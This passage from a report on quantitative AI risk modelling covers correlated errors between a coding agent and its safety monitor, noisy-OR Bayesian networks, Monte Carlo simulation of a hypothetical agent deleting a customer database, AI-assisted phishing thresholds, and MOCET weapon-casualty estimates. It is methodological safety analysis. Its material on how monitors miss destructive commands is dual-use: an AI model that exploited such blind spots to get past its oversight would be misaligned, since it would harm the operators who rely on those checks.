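where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ̄* their average correlation. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are worth about 2.2 independent ones, and no number of additional judges with the same correlation could raise this above 2.6. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling products for online shops, 21 judges were worth about 2.6, although the panel still outperformed every individual judge. On Colombian law, a majority vote of 15 AI models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best one alone was right 90.5% of the time.

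Voting results can understate the usefulness of extra barriers, because one alarm is enough to halt a command. At least one of the 15 AI models answered correctly on 98.4% of the Colombian questions. A company that halted every command flagged by any of 15 monitors might miss very few harmful ones, but it would also have to deal with the false alarms from all 15.

Buying the two barriers from different developers helps less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 AI models from five families on true and false claims, reading the models' judgements from their internal activity. In one version of the test, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. In another version, that share rose slightly. For the company's barriers, the same change in correlation would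 reduce joint failures from 6.3% to 5.1%. Halving the monitor's miss rate instead, with the correlation unchanged, would reduce them to 4.2%.

Using a different kind of AI system doesn't guarantee different errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors between language models and a separate class of automated judge. The pattern is even stronger in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of AI models from three developers, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. That correlation is between the sizes of forecasting errors, so it can't be used in the formula for two barriers, but it is a reason for caution about treating several AI models as a panel of independent experts.

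The coding agent may share errors with its monitor too. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrated less accurate AI models, especially those from the judge's own company, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same one. If the agent mistakes a live database for a test copy and deletes it, a monitor from the same developer may be more likely to make the same mistake. A barrier that doesn't depend on recognising the danger, such as a backup the agent can't access, avoids this common cause.

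None of these experiments tested monitors on an agent's commands, so the company can't use them to estimate its own correlation, but they do make independence a poor default assumption. The company could run both barriers on the same 400 destructive commands and count the ones both miss. It would expect about 17 at the rate in the example and 8 if the barriers were independent, a difference usually large enough to notice. Including enough unfamiliar contexts would be harder, because the engineers writing the test may not have thought of them.

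### Noisy-OR gates and leaks

Filling in the tables is usually the most laborious part of building a network. A node with *n* yes-or-no parents needs 2ⁿ rows, so each new parent doubles the number of rows. If the company listed ten conditions that could make the monitor miss a command, it would need 1,024 estimates.

A noisy-OR gate reduces this to one number for each cause. The analyst estimates the probability *p*ᵢ that cause *i* would be enough to produce the effect, and assumes that the causes act independently. The effect is then absent only if every cause that is present fails to produce it. Analysts often add a leak, *p*₀, which is the probability that the effect occurs when none of the listed causes is present:

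$$P(\text{effect}) = 1 - (1 - p_0) \prod_{i \text{ present}} (1 - p_i)$$

The monitor's leak is its 15% miss rate in familiar contexts. An unfamiliar context raises the rate to 65%, which corresponds to a *p*₁ of about 0.59. Suppose the agent sometimes puts a command inside a script, and that this alone would defeat the monitor half the time. The gate then gives a miss rate of 57.5% for a script in a familiar context and 82.5% in an unfamiliar one. The analyst has to supply only three numbers instead of four, or 11 instead of 1,024 if there are ten causes.

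Some effects need all their causes, such as an attack that succeeds only if every step does. *Intelligent tutoring systems by Bayesian nets with noisy gates* (2024) describes a noisy-AND gate for these cases.

Henrion compared the noisy-OR gate with a full set of estimates from the plant pathologist. One node, late growth in an apple tree, had three possible causes, so the full table needed eight numbers and the gate needed four. The pathologist had put the chance of late growth at 90% after late pruning and a warm autumn, and the gate gave 91%. For a symptom whose full table needed 18 numbers, an extended gate used five, and its results differed from the pathologist's by at most 0.15. This is good evidence that the gate can reproduce an expert's opinion, though it doesn't show that the opinion was right.

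Needing fewer numbers made much larger networks practical. *Knowledge Engineering for Large Belief Networks* (Pradhan, Provan and colleagues, 2013; first published in 1994) described a network for liver and bile-duct diseases with 448 nodes and 908 arrows. Diseases had four levels of severity. A four-level node with five four-level parents would need 3,072 numbers in a full table, but only 60 with the paper's version of the gate. The whole network was specified with a little over 560 probabilities.

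A noisy-OR gate gives the wrong answer when causes interact. If two conditions are each harmless alone but disastrous together, the gate will assign a low probability to harm even when both are present. The leak allows only for unknown causes of effects already in the network, much as Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category allows for unknown scenarios, and analysts still have to estimate its probability. It does not cover the agent sending customer records to an outsider if the network has no node for that harm.

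### The Berkeley threshold network

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, University of California, Berkeley, January 2026) proposed using Bayesian networks to judge when AI has made cyberattacks intolerably dangerous. The researchers reviewed the thresholds that AI developers had published. Many were yes-or-no tests of what an AI model could do, and many used undefined phrases such as "meaningful uplift", where uplift is the change in a risk when an attacker has access to AI. The researchers wanted a probability that analysts could update as evidence arrived.

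An AI model would cross their sample threshold if its knowledge, use of tools and ease of access changed attackers' methods enough to outpace defenders, or caused a "rapid or dramatic shift" in the threat. They divided the methods into six areas, including reconnaissance, writing exploits and social engineering (manipulating people into giving information or access). They then developed one part of social engineering, phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages that appear to come from a trusted source.

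The phishing network's attack nodes are the AI model's command of language, the credibility of the message and the type of attacker. Its defence nodes are the detection rate and how quickly defenders adapt. The final node is whether an employee opens a malicious email. Analysts would enter prior probabilities for the nodes without parents, fill in the conditional probability tables for the others and calculate a baseline. When a new AI model did better on a test of persuasive writing, they would enter the result and recalculate. They could also set the final node to "opened" and work backwards to the most likely causes, or vary one input at a time to find which defence made the most difference.

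Jackson and colleagues called the phishing network illustrative. They listed kinds of evidence for its nodes, such as capability tests, simulated attacks and reports on criminal activity, but did not convert them into conditional probabilities. They did not calculate the probability that any AI model had crossed the threshold, and they acknowledged that no standard method existed for turning test results into such probabilities. They also left tests of the network's validity to future research.

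The figures they cited show why the conversion is difficult. In a 2024 experiment by Heiding and others, people clicked on 54% of phishing messages written by an automated AI system, compared with 12% of conventional ones. An AI detector in the study caught 97.25% of phishing messages. Multiplying 54% by the 2.75% that the detector missed suggests that people would click on about 1.5% of the AI-written messages sent. But better writing could make a message both harder to detect and more tempting, so the messages that got through might be the most persuasive. The AI model's writing skill would then be a common cause of both failures, and the analyst would need separate detection and click rates for each level of skill.

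Even a complete phishing network would not give the probability of crossing the threshold, because its final node gives a probability for one email, while the harm also depends on how many emails attackers send and what they do once someone opens one. If attackers used AI to send ten times as many messages, the number opened could rise tenfold with no change in the final node. Jackson and colleagues discussed the volume of attacks, which a usable network would have to include. Analysts would also have to decide what counts as a "dramatic" shift before they could estimate its probability.

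### What networks can do with scarce data

Jackson and colleagues argued that networks "handle data scarcity while still producing meaningful results", citing networks for ship collisions, accidents at chemical plants and damage to ecosystems. They wrote that Monte Carlo simulation typically needs established historical data. Scarce data is a weak reason to prefer networks, because an analyst can also run a simulation on ranges supplied by experts, as Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) did for cyberattacks in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. When experts' guesses fill gaps in the data, the results of either method depend on those guesses.

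A network can make use of scarce data. If the company has tested its monitor in only a few unfamiliar contexts, it can enter the results in the relevant row of the monitor's table without needing a history of lost databases. The calculation can also expose inconsistencies in an expert's beliefs. According to the network built from his own estimates, Henrion's pathologist had overestimated the value of fungicide in some typical cases. He changed his mind after going through the reasoning behind this result.

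How far a little evidence can move the answer depends on the prior. Bayes' theorem has a simple form in terms of odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't:

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{true})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{false})}$$

A joint failure of the company's barriers is about 48 times as likely in an unfamiliar context as in a familiar one. With a prior of 10%, this gives the posterior of 84%. An analyst who thought that only 1% of commands arose in unfamiliar contexts would get 33% from the same incident. The two analysts' odds differ by a factor of 11 both before and after the incident. The company could largely settle their disagreement by counting how many of a few hundred logged commands came from unfamiliar contexts. For an attack that has never happened, there may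 be nothing comparable to count, and if there is no evidence, the posterior equals the prior.

Small errors in the other tables can matter just as much. In Henrion's network, the weather made cold damage in the region 95% likely, but nobody had reported any. The pathologist thought there was a 2.5% chance of no reports if the damage was real, which lowered the probability of damage to 33%. If the pathologist had said 10%, it would have been 67%. Few experts could reliably tell 2.5% from 10% without data.

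Jackson and colleagues suggested combining expert opinion with data by treating the opinion as a set of imaginary observations. Suppose an expert expects employees to open 30% of AI-written phishing emails, but in a trial they open six out of ten. If the analyst treats the opinion as equivalent to 100 emails, the combined estimate is 33%. If it is equivalent to ten, the estimate is 45%. How many emails the opinion counts for is another judgement, and it has a large effect on the result when there are only ten real emails.

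Adding detail won't solve the problem. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which shares several authors with the Berkeley proposal, came out of a workshop whose participants doubted that current data justified more complex risk models. They also warned that extra detail could give a false sense of accuracy. The coding agent's network needs only six estimates: one for how often contexts are unfamiliar, two for each program and one for the backup. The company could test all six, which makes this network easier to trust than a much larger one whose tables nobody can check.

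## Monte Carlo simulation: carrying uncertainty through to the result

The coding agent's event tree gives one answer, 0.02 permanent losses a year, because the analyst entered one number for each input. But the company doesn't know exactly how often its agent issues destructive commands or how often each barrier fails. In Monte Carlo simulation, the analyst describes each uncertain input with a probability distribution, which gives the probability that its value lies in any particular range. A computer then repeats three steps:

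1. It draws one value at random from each input's distribution.
2. It calculates the result from those values, as if they were correct.
3. It stores the result and starts again, usually for thousands of runs.

In one run, the computer might draw 31 commands a year, miss rates of 7% for the permission check and 26% for the monitor, and a 4% failure rate for the backup. Multiplying these gives 0.023 losses a year. In the next run, it might draw 14 commands and rates of 12%, 35% and 9%, which gives 0.053. After 10,000 runs, the analyst averages the results to get the mean and sorts them to find the percentiles. The 500th smallest result is the 5th percentile, the 9,500th is the 95th, and the range between them is a 90% interval.

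Researchers have used this procedure on problems ranging from instrument readings to existential risk from AI. JCGM (2008), an international guide to using it in measurement, treats an input's distribution as a description of what someone knows about the input, and cautions against reading it as how often each value occurs. The 90% interval for the coding agent likewise describes what someone knows about the number of losses, so it doesn't mean the number will fall within the interval in 90% of years.

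### Choosing the input distributions

The beta distribution suits probabilities, because it covers only values from 0 to 1. Its height at a probability *p* is proportional to

$$p^{\,a-1}(1-p)^{\,b-1}$$

where *a* and *b* set its shape. It is convenient when there are test results. If the company starts by treating every miss rate as equally likely and the monitor then misses 8 out of 40 destructive commands, the posterior is a beta distribution with *a* = 9 (the misses plus one) and *b* = 33 (the catches plus one). Its 90% interval runs from about 12% to 32%. If the monitor missed 80 out of 400, the interval would narrow to about 17% to 24%.

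A PERT distribution is a beta distribution stretched to fit between any two limits. The analyst needs a lowest value *a*, a most likely value *m* and a highest value *b*, and the mean is

$$\mu = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}$$

For example, an engineer might estimate that the agent issues between 5 and 80 destructive commands a year, most likely 20. A PERT distribution with these values has a mean of 27.5. PERT suits quantities for which there are few data but specialists can give a best guess and a range. In their cyberattack models, Murray and colleagues used PERT for quantities such as the number of attackers, and used beta distributions for probabilities. Their experts also said how confident they were that the true value lay within the range, so the analysts could set the outer limits wider than the experts' highest and lowest plausible values.

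A quantity has a lognormal distribution if its logarithm follows a bell curve. The distribution suits positive quantities that an analyst knows only to within a factor, such as the cost of a breach. If the 95th percentile is three times the median, the 5th percentile is a third of the median. Unlike a PERT distribution, a lognormal has no upper limit. The engineer's PERT distribution gives no chance of more than 80 commands a year, whereas a lognormal with a median of 20 and a 95th percentile of 60 gives a chance of about 2%.

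Such differences matter most when rare, extreme losses make up much of the average. Murray and colleagues mentioned the lognormal as an option for costs but left it out to keep their method simple. They conceded that they had probably underestimated the risk of extreme losses, mainly because their experts gave ranges for the average loss, not for how much losses might vary between attacks.

### The coding agent with uncertain inputs

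Suppose the company treats its four original numbers as medians and gives each a lognormal distribution whose 95th percentile is three times the median.

| Input | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive commands a year | 6.7 | 20 | 60 | 25 |
| Permission check misses | 3.3% | 10% | 30% | 12.5% |
| Monitor misses | 6.7% | 20% | 60% | 25% |
| Backup fails | 1.7% | 5% | 15% | 6.25% |

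The barriers fail independently, as in the original event tree. For now, the uncertainties are independent too, so a high draw for one input doesn't make a high draw for another more likely. The median is still 0.02 losses a year, but the mean is about 0.049, or one loss every 20 years instead of every 50. The mean is higher because a lognormal distribution stretches further above its median than below it. Each input's mean is 25% higher than its median, and multiplying four such inputs gives a mean about 2.4 times the median.

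The 90% interval runs from about 0.0022 to 0.18, a factor of nine on either side of the median. If all four inputs were at their 95th percentiles, the result would be 81 times the median, but independent draws are rarely all that high at once. Low values of some inputs usually offset part of the effect of high values of others.

In about 0.8% of runs, the lognormal distribution produces an impossible miss rate for the monitor, above 100%. The analyst has to cap sampled probabilities at 1 or use a beta distribution instead. Here the cap lowers the mean by only about 1%.

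### When the uncertainties move together

The four estimates may all be wrong in the same direction. The company might have tested the permission check, the monitor and the backup on the same set of simple commands, or the same optimistic engineer might have supplied every number. This differs from the common cause in the Bayesian network, where an unfamiliar context makes both programs more likely to miss a particular command. Here the programs may miss commands independently, but the company's estimates of their miss rates share an error.

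In the extreme case, all inputs are at the same percentile within each run. The median is still 0.02, but the 90% interval now runs from about 0.00025 to 1.62, or from one loss in 4,000 years to more than three every two years. The cap also matters more, lowering the mean from about 0.71 to 0.52, because runs with an impossible miss rate for the monitor now have very high values for every other input.

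Both simulations use the same range for each input. Assuming independence made the overall interval far narrower and reduced the mean by a factor of more than ten. An analyst without evidence that the uncertainties are independent should therefore not treat the narrow interval as the safe default.

Nuclear analysts call this problem state-of-knowledge correlation. It arises, for instance, when they use one pool of data to estimate the failure rate of every valve of the same type. If the pool contains too few failures, the estimate is too low for all the valves, so the computer should draw one failure rate per run and apply it to them all. EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, has published guidance on handling it.

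Most cases lie between complete independence and complete dependence. A copula is a function that combines separate distributions into a joint one without changing any of them:

$$F(x_1, \dots, x_n) = C\big(F_1(x_1), \dots, F_n(x_n)\big)$$

Here *F*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) is the probability that input *i* is no higher than *x*ᵢ, *F* is the probability that this is true of every input at once, and *C* is the copula. If the inputs are independent, *C* multiplies the separate probabilities. To use a copula, the computer draws a set of related percentiles, one for each input, and converts each percentile to a value using that input's own distribution. With a copula based on the bell curve and a correlation of 0.5 between each pair of inputs, the company's interval runs from roughly 0.0006 to 0.64.

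The correlation and the type of copula are also inputs that someone has to estimate. With a Gaussian (bell-curve) copula, several inputs are rarely extreme together, even if they are fairly strongly correlated. Other types make this much more common, and the company is unlikely to have the data to choose between them.

Murray and colleagues discussed copulas but chose a simpler approach, which picks one expert at random in each run and draws every input from that expert's distributions. Suppose one expert puts all four of the coding agent's inputs at three times their medians and another puts them all at a third. Drawing every input from the same expert gives either 1.62 or 0.00025 losses a year. Picking an expert separately for each input would give one of these extremes in only one run in eight and would hide the disagreement. However, using one expert per run preserves only the correlations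 between the experts' views and can't correct an error that all the experts share.

### Two loops for two kinds of uncertainty

So far, each run has produced a long-run average, such as 0.023 losses a year, and the spread between runs has come entirely from epistemic uncertainty. The company may also want to know what could happen in a particular year, which depends on chance as well. The analyst can represent this aleatory uncertainty by adding a second loop inside the first. The outer loop repeatedly draws the four inputs. For each draw, the inner loop holds those inputs fixed, simulates many years and counts the losses in each.

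About 0.2% of the simulated years contain a loss when the outer loop draws inputs that imply 0.0022 losses a year, and about 16% do when the inputs imply 0.18. If the uncertainties are independent, the company can therefore be 90% confident that its annual chance of a loss is between about 0.2% and 16%.

Mixing the two loops can give a wrong answer. The chance of at least one loss over ten years is about 27%, averaged over all the outer draws. It would be about 36% if the computer drew new inputs for every simulated year. That would treat the monitor's miss rate as changing at random each year, but the company is uncertain about a single rate that applies in all ten years. With the original four numbers and no uncertainty, the chance is 18%.

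*Two-Dimensional Monte Carlo Simulation and Beyond* (Simon, 1999) compared four ways of simulating the risk from one polluted site: a single loop, two versions with two loops, and a method that allowed for changes in the pollution over time. Estimates of the risk to highly exposed people ranged from 0.0002 to 0.0033, a factor of about 16, and the fourth method gave the lowest. Murray and colleagues used a single loop for their cyberattack models, covering only epistemic uncertainty, and listed a second loop as a possible extension.

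### What more runs can and cannot fix

Because the draws are random, two simulations with the same inputs give slightly different results. The typical size of this sampling error in the mean is

$$\text{standard error} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where *s* is the standard deviation of the results and *n* is the number of runs. For the coding agent with independent uncertainties, *s* is about 0.11. With 10,000 runs, the estimated mean of 0.049 has a standard error of 0.001, and with a million runs the error is a tenth of that.

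The 90% interval would still be 0.0022 to 0.18 after a billion runs. It is wide because the company is uncertain about the inputs, and only evidence about the agent, the barriers or the backup can narrow it. The US Environmental Protection Agency accepts Monte Carlo analysis provided the analyst has adequate data and credible assumptions.

Sampling error becomes a serious problem when the computer simulates a rare event directly. For an event with a small probability *p*, the standard error after *n* runs is about 1/√(*np*) as a fraction of *p*. Estimating a probability of one in a million to within 10% takes about 100 million runs, which would produce the event about 100 times, give or take 10. If each run took a minute, one computer would need 190 years. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) makes the same point about road traffic, where the chance of a crash at any given moment is between one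 in a billion and one in a million, so that even enormous datasets give noisy estimates.

The company avoids this problem when it multiplies known probabilities along an event tree, because each run gives a loss frequency even if no loss occurs. It would face the problem if it instead ran the real agent on a copy of its servers and waited for a disaster.

### Importance sampling

An analyst can make a rare event common in the simulation and then correct for having done so. In importance sampling, the computer draws situations from an altered distribution *q*, in which dangerous ones are more frequent, instead of the real distribution *p*. It gives each run a weight equal to the real probability of that situation divided by the altered one:

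$$P(A) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, I_A(x_i)$$

Here *x*ᵢ is the situation in run *i*, and *I*ₐ is 1 if the event *A* happens and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose, as in the Bayesian network, that 10% of destructive commands arise in unfamiliar contexts, where the permission check and the monitor often fail together. The company could draw half of its test commands from unfamiliar contexts. Each of these would have a weight of 0.1/0.5, or 0.2, and each of the others 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. On average, the weighted share of commands that get past both safeguards would still be 4.25%, but the company would need fewer than half as many tests for the same precision. The gain can be much larger for rarer events. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) reports that, in a simulation of cars with adaptive cruise control, cutting the error by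 a factor of ten took about 100 times as many runs with ordinary sampling, but only about ten times as many with importance sampling.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, used the method to test Autoware.Universe, an open-source program for driving cars. They simulated about 3,500 laps of the University of Michigan's test track, with roundabouts, traffic lights and other vehicles. Part I, a companion paper, explains the technique. At each moment, the simulator identifies the vehicle most likely to cause a crash, based on how often human drivers make each manoeuvre and how likely that manoeuvre is to end in a collision. It makes that vehicle's dangerous manoeuvres more frequent while the others drive normally. Each lap's weight is the product of the ratios of real to altered probabilities during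 the lap.

Liu and colleagues estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers. They also found faults that nobody had been looking for, including one that left the car stuck in a roundabout, which the software's developers then fixed. To check the simulator, they ran it with only human-like drivers and got 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. They had already adjusted the simulated drivers' errors to match crash statistics, so this agreement is weaker support for the simulator than it appears. They also gave the software the true positions of other vehicles, so the estimated crash rate excludes crashes caused by failing to detect them.

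The test was also fairly easy for the method because crashes were frequent. At the rate Liu and colleagues found, ordinary simulation would produce 100 crashes in about 33,000 miles. For software as safe as a human driver, it would take about 33 million miles, so importance sampling would be far more valuable. Liu and colleagues wrote that their approach speeds up testing by orders of magnitude, but gave no exact figure for Autoware.

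Applying the method to a coding agent would be harder. To calculate the weights, the company would have to know how often each kind of situation occurs in real use. It would also need a good idea of which situations are dangerous. Liu and colleagues predicted crashes using a model of human driving in place of the software. If an AI system fails in situations that its testers consider harmless, the altered distribution may rarely include them. Those that do appear will have large weights, so the estimate can look stable through thousands of runs and then jump. Weighting can't correct for a dangerous situation that the altered distribution leaves out altogether.

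### Finding the inputs that matter most

After a simulation, the company may want to know which input to measure better or which change has raised its risk most. Shapley attribution, which comes from game theory, divides a total among several contributors. The analyst adds the contributors one at a time in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the result:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

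In each order, *S* is the set of contributors added before *i*, and *f* is the result with only those contributors included.

Suppose an update makes the agent issue 40 destructive commands a year instead of 20 and raises the monitor's miss rate from 20% to 60%. The loss frequency rises from 0.02 to 0.12. The extra commands add 0.02 if the analyst changes the number of commands first, and 0.06 if the analyst changes the miss rate first. On average they add 0.04, so by this measure 40% of the increase is due to the extra commands and 60% to the higher miss rate.

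*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses Shapley attribution to divide the change in risk among the risk factors when attackers gain access to AI. The calculation uses logarithms because the factors multiply. The order in which the factors are changed then makes no difference, and each factor's share depends only on how many times larger it has become. No single factor contributed most in all nine of the paper's attack scenarios. For the coding agent's update, the number of commands accounts for 39% of the logarithmic change in risk and the miss rate for 61%.

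The same idea can divide uncertainty, rather than a change, among the inputs. An input's Shapley effect is its average share of the variance in the results. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) explains that these shares remain meaningful when the inputs are correlated, unlike Sobol indices, an older measure. But correlation can still make them a misleading guide to what to test. The coding agent's four inputs each have a share of 25%, whether their uncertainties are independent or perfectly correlated. If they are independent, learning the monitor's exact miss rate would narrow the 90% interval only from a factor of nine either way to a factor of about 6.7. If they are perfectly correlated, learning any one input would reveal the other three and remove all the uncertainty.

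Variance also describes skewed results poorly, because a few extreme runs can dominate it. Borgonovo's delta uses the whole distribution instead. The analyst fixes one input at a particular value, sees how far the distribution of results shifts, and averages this shift over the input's possible values:

$$\delta_i = \frac{1}{2}\,E\left[\int \big|f_Y(y) - f_{Y \mid X_i}(y)\big|\,dy\right]$$

Here *f*ᵧ is the distribution of results when every input varies, and the other term is the distribution when input *X*ᵢ is fixed. Delta is zero if the input has no effect on the results, and it can't exceed 1. It also works with correlated inputs (*Uncertainty Modeling and Analysis of the European X-ray Free Electron Laser Cavities*, 2019). An analyst can estimate delta from an existing simulation by sorting the runs into groups by the value of one input and comparing each group's results with the full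 set of results. When Murray, Quarks and colleagues did this kind of analysis for the cyberattack scenarios, the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage all contributed similar amounts of uncertainty.

Both measures depend on the ranges the analyst chose. If an overconfident engineer gave the backup's failure rate a very narrow range, that rate would rank as unimportant on both measures, and the company might never test the input it understood least.

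### MOCET: an estimate of biological and chemical risk

Kim and Potluri (2025), in *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring*, tried to estimate how many casualties could result if people without specialist training followed an AI model's instructions for making a biological or chemical weapon. They divided the instructions into steps, estimated the probability *p*ᵢ that each would succeed, and simulated attempts in which every step had to succeed. The MOCET score is the expected number of casualties per attempt, and a cumulative score multiplies this by the number of attempts a year:

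$$\text{MOCET} = W \times \prod_i p_i, \qquad \text{Cumulative MOCET} = r \times \text{MOCET}$$

*W* is the average number of casualties in past attacks with the same agent, and *r* is the yearly number of attempts. All three inputs are based partly on data, but each also requires a large assumption.

| Input | Data | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Success of each step | Results on the 20 most similar benchmark questions | A step that looks correct will work in practice |
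| Casualties per attack | Five past attacks with sarin and six with anthrax | A novice's attack would do as much harm |
| Attempts a year | 30 mass murders in 2017 | The same number of people would attempt such an attack |

Kim and Potluri tested a small open AI model that had been retrained with weaker safety restrictions. For sarin, the estimated chance of success was 0.82% and past attacks had caused an average of 2,315 deaths and injuries, giving scores of 18.94 per attempt and 568 a year. For anthrax, the estimated chance was 1.18%, and the scores were 0.58 per attempt and 17.5 a year.

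They also asked two people with PhD-level expertise to rate the instructions. The raters put the chance of success at 0.5% for sarin, fairly close to the automated estimate, but at 16.5% for anthrax, 14 times the automated estimate. Using their figure would raise the anthrax score from 0.58 to about 8. Kim and Potluri described the scores as order-of-magnitude estimates, but these two anthrax scores differ by more than an order of magnitude.

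Multiplying 0.82% by 2,315 gives almost exactly the same sarin score as the simulation. The random trials show how outcomes vary if the step probabilities are right, but not how uncertain those probabilities, the casualties or the number of attempts are. Kim and Potluri argued that deviations of about 10% in the step probabilities would change the score by only about 1%. Their calculation assumes that the step probabilities vary around a correct average, so most of the errors cancel. If every estimate were 10% too high, the score for a ten-step plan would be about 2.6 times the correct value.

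The assumption that correct information is enough probably matters more. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes uplift in information as large, but uplift across the whole process of carrying out an attack as low and uncertain. Kim and Potluri acknowledged this assumption. They also acknowledged assuming that the attacker cannot check the answers or ask follow-up questions, which biases the estimate in the other direction. They did not calculate a score for someone working without AI, so the figure of 568 casualties a year for sarin is not an estimate of how much the AI model adds to the risk.

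## Where the input numbers come from

A simulation carries uncertainty about its inputs through to the result, but an analyst has to supply those inputs. Event trees, Bayesian networks and Monte Carlo simulations all use the same four kinds of number.

| Input | Example for the coding agent | Possible source |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of the initiating event | 20 destructive commands a year | The agent's logs |
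| Conditional failure probability | The monitor misses 20% of destructive commands | Tests of the monitor |
| Dependence between failures | Both programs miss the same command 4.25% of the time | Tests of both programs on the same commands |
| Size of the harm | The cost of losing the customer database | Accounts and insurance claims |

Reactor analysts can take many of their numbers from maintenance records. Plant operators record how often a pump has to start and how often it fails, so an analyst can divide failures by starts to get a failure rate. If 100 plants each test an emergency pump once a month for a year and six of the 1,200 tests fail, the failure rate is 0.5%. Pumps of the same make do much the same job for decades, so old records remain useful. A coding agent may get a new AI model every few months, and its failures depend on what people ask it to do, so last year's failure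 rate may no longer apply.

Even nuclear reactor analysts lacked records for some of the numbers they needed. For a 1990 study of severe accidents at five American plants, several hundred experts spent years estimating hundreds of quantities, according to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026). AI risk analysts have much less data to start with. Murray and colleagues found so little data on harm directly linked to AI that they could not easily check their cyberattack models against experience.

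### Incident databases

The AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies mostly on news reports, held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports about them in October 2025, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). The OECD runs a larger monitor that scans the world's news every day and listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards in early December 2026. The total includes more than accidents. For example, one of the newest entries was a lawsuit over the use of a product database to train ChatGPT.

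Neither collection records how often people used AI without anything going wrong. Booth (2026), a reporter at *Time*, wrote that reports in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that there were more in the first ten months of 2025 than in all of 2024. But people were also using AI much more. If coding agents deleted data 20 times in 10 million sessions one year and 40 times in 50 million sessions the next, the count would double while the rate fell from 2 to 0.8 per million sessions. An analyst with only the database would see the count double but couldn't calculate the rate.

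The OECD compares incidents with the total amount of AI news instead. Its website describes incidents as a falling share of that news, while a presentation by the OECD team calls the share stable. This share doesn't measure harm per use, and it would fall if journalists wrote more about product launches, even if AI systems were no safer. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* proposes a better comparison, using a separate measure of exposure for each kind of AI system. It also corrects for the delay between an event and its report, and uses Google search data to allow for changes in public attention. The accuracy of the resulting rates depends on how closely the chosen measure of exposure matches actual use.

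Many incidents never reach a database. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes a series of filters that an incident must pass first. For example, someone must recognise the harm as an AI failure, and the information must reach a person who will report it. The losses compound, so if people recognised half of all incidents, passed on a fifth of those and got half of the resulting reports into a database, the database would contain 5% of all incidents.

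An analyst could multiply the count by 20 if the 5% were known and applied to every kind of incident, but the rate almost certainly varies between kinds. A shocking chatbot reply that spreads on social media is very likely to be included, whereas a credit-scoring system that penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country may never be. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, acknowledges that large English-speaking companies are over-represented. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that slow harms such as emotional dependence rarely produce a single event to report.

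The bias also changes over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that public interest in AI increases reporting just as use is growing, but that journalists may lose interest in individual failures once AI becomes routine. Editors' priorities also affect the counts. The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, and Atherton (2026) attributed some to work through older reports and one cluster to a concentrated collection of reporting on Kosovo. Anyone plotting incidents by entry date might mistake that cluster for a sudden rise in failures there.

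Incident databases also lack the detail that an event tree needs. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists activity logs, system descriptions and information about the system's tools among the missing items. An entry might record that a coding agent deleted a database, which is the end state, but not whether a permission check failed or whether the company had one.

Establishing that AI caused the harm can be equally hard. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes that public lists of software vulnerabilities usually don't record whether attackers used AI, even when other sources confirm it. As criminals come to use AI routinely, there will also be fewer attacks without AI to compare with. Figures for the size of harm have the same weakness. Losses from cyber-enabled crime reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, according to the Forecasting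 Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. An analyst can use the total to check whether a model's predicted losses are absurdly high, but not to work out how much of the increase is due to AI.

### Probabilities from news reports

Fumagalli, Nicoletti and colleagues (2026), in *News-Informed Probabilistic Models for AI Risk Analysis*, built a probabilistic model directly from the OECD's news items. After removing duplicates, they used a small language model to identify the AI system in each item, its purpose, the people at risk and the hazards, using a fixed vocabulary. They chose this language model from three candidates by comparing the output with 100 hand-labelled items. A program then counted how often the terms occurred together and turned the counts into probabilities. A user can ask which hazards occur with a given type of system, or trace a chain from badly labelled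 training data to a rejected job applicant.

In one example, the probabilities that facial recognition falls into each of the EU AI Act's risk categories were shares of news items. They were 0.333 for "unacceptable", 0.167 for "high", 0.167 for "limited" and 0.333 for "minimal". These shares don't measure the chance that a facial recognition system will harm someone, because the news seldom reports when these systems work.

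The shares are all multiples of one-sixth, so they could come from as few as six items. In the example, a system gets a warning if at least 30% of its items fall in the unacceptable category. If two out of six did, adding one item in any other category would lower the share to two-sevenths, or 28.6%, and cancel the warning.

The paper also mislabels a conditional probability. To link a source *S* to a target *T*, Fumagalli and colleagues divided the number of times they occur together by the number of times the source occurs. They called the result *P*(*S* | *T*), but it is the reverse:

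$$\frac{\text{Count}(S,T)}{\text{Count}(S)} = P(T \mid S)$$

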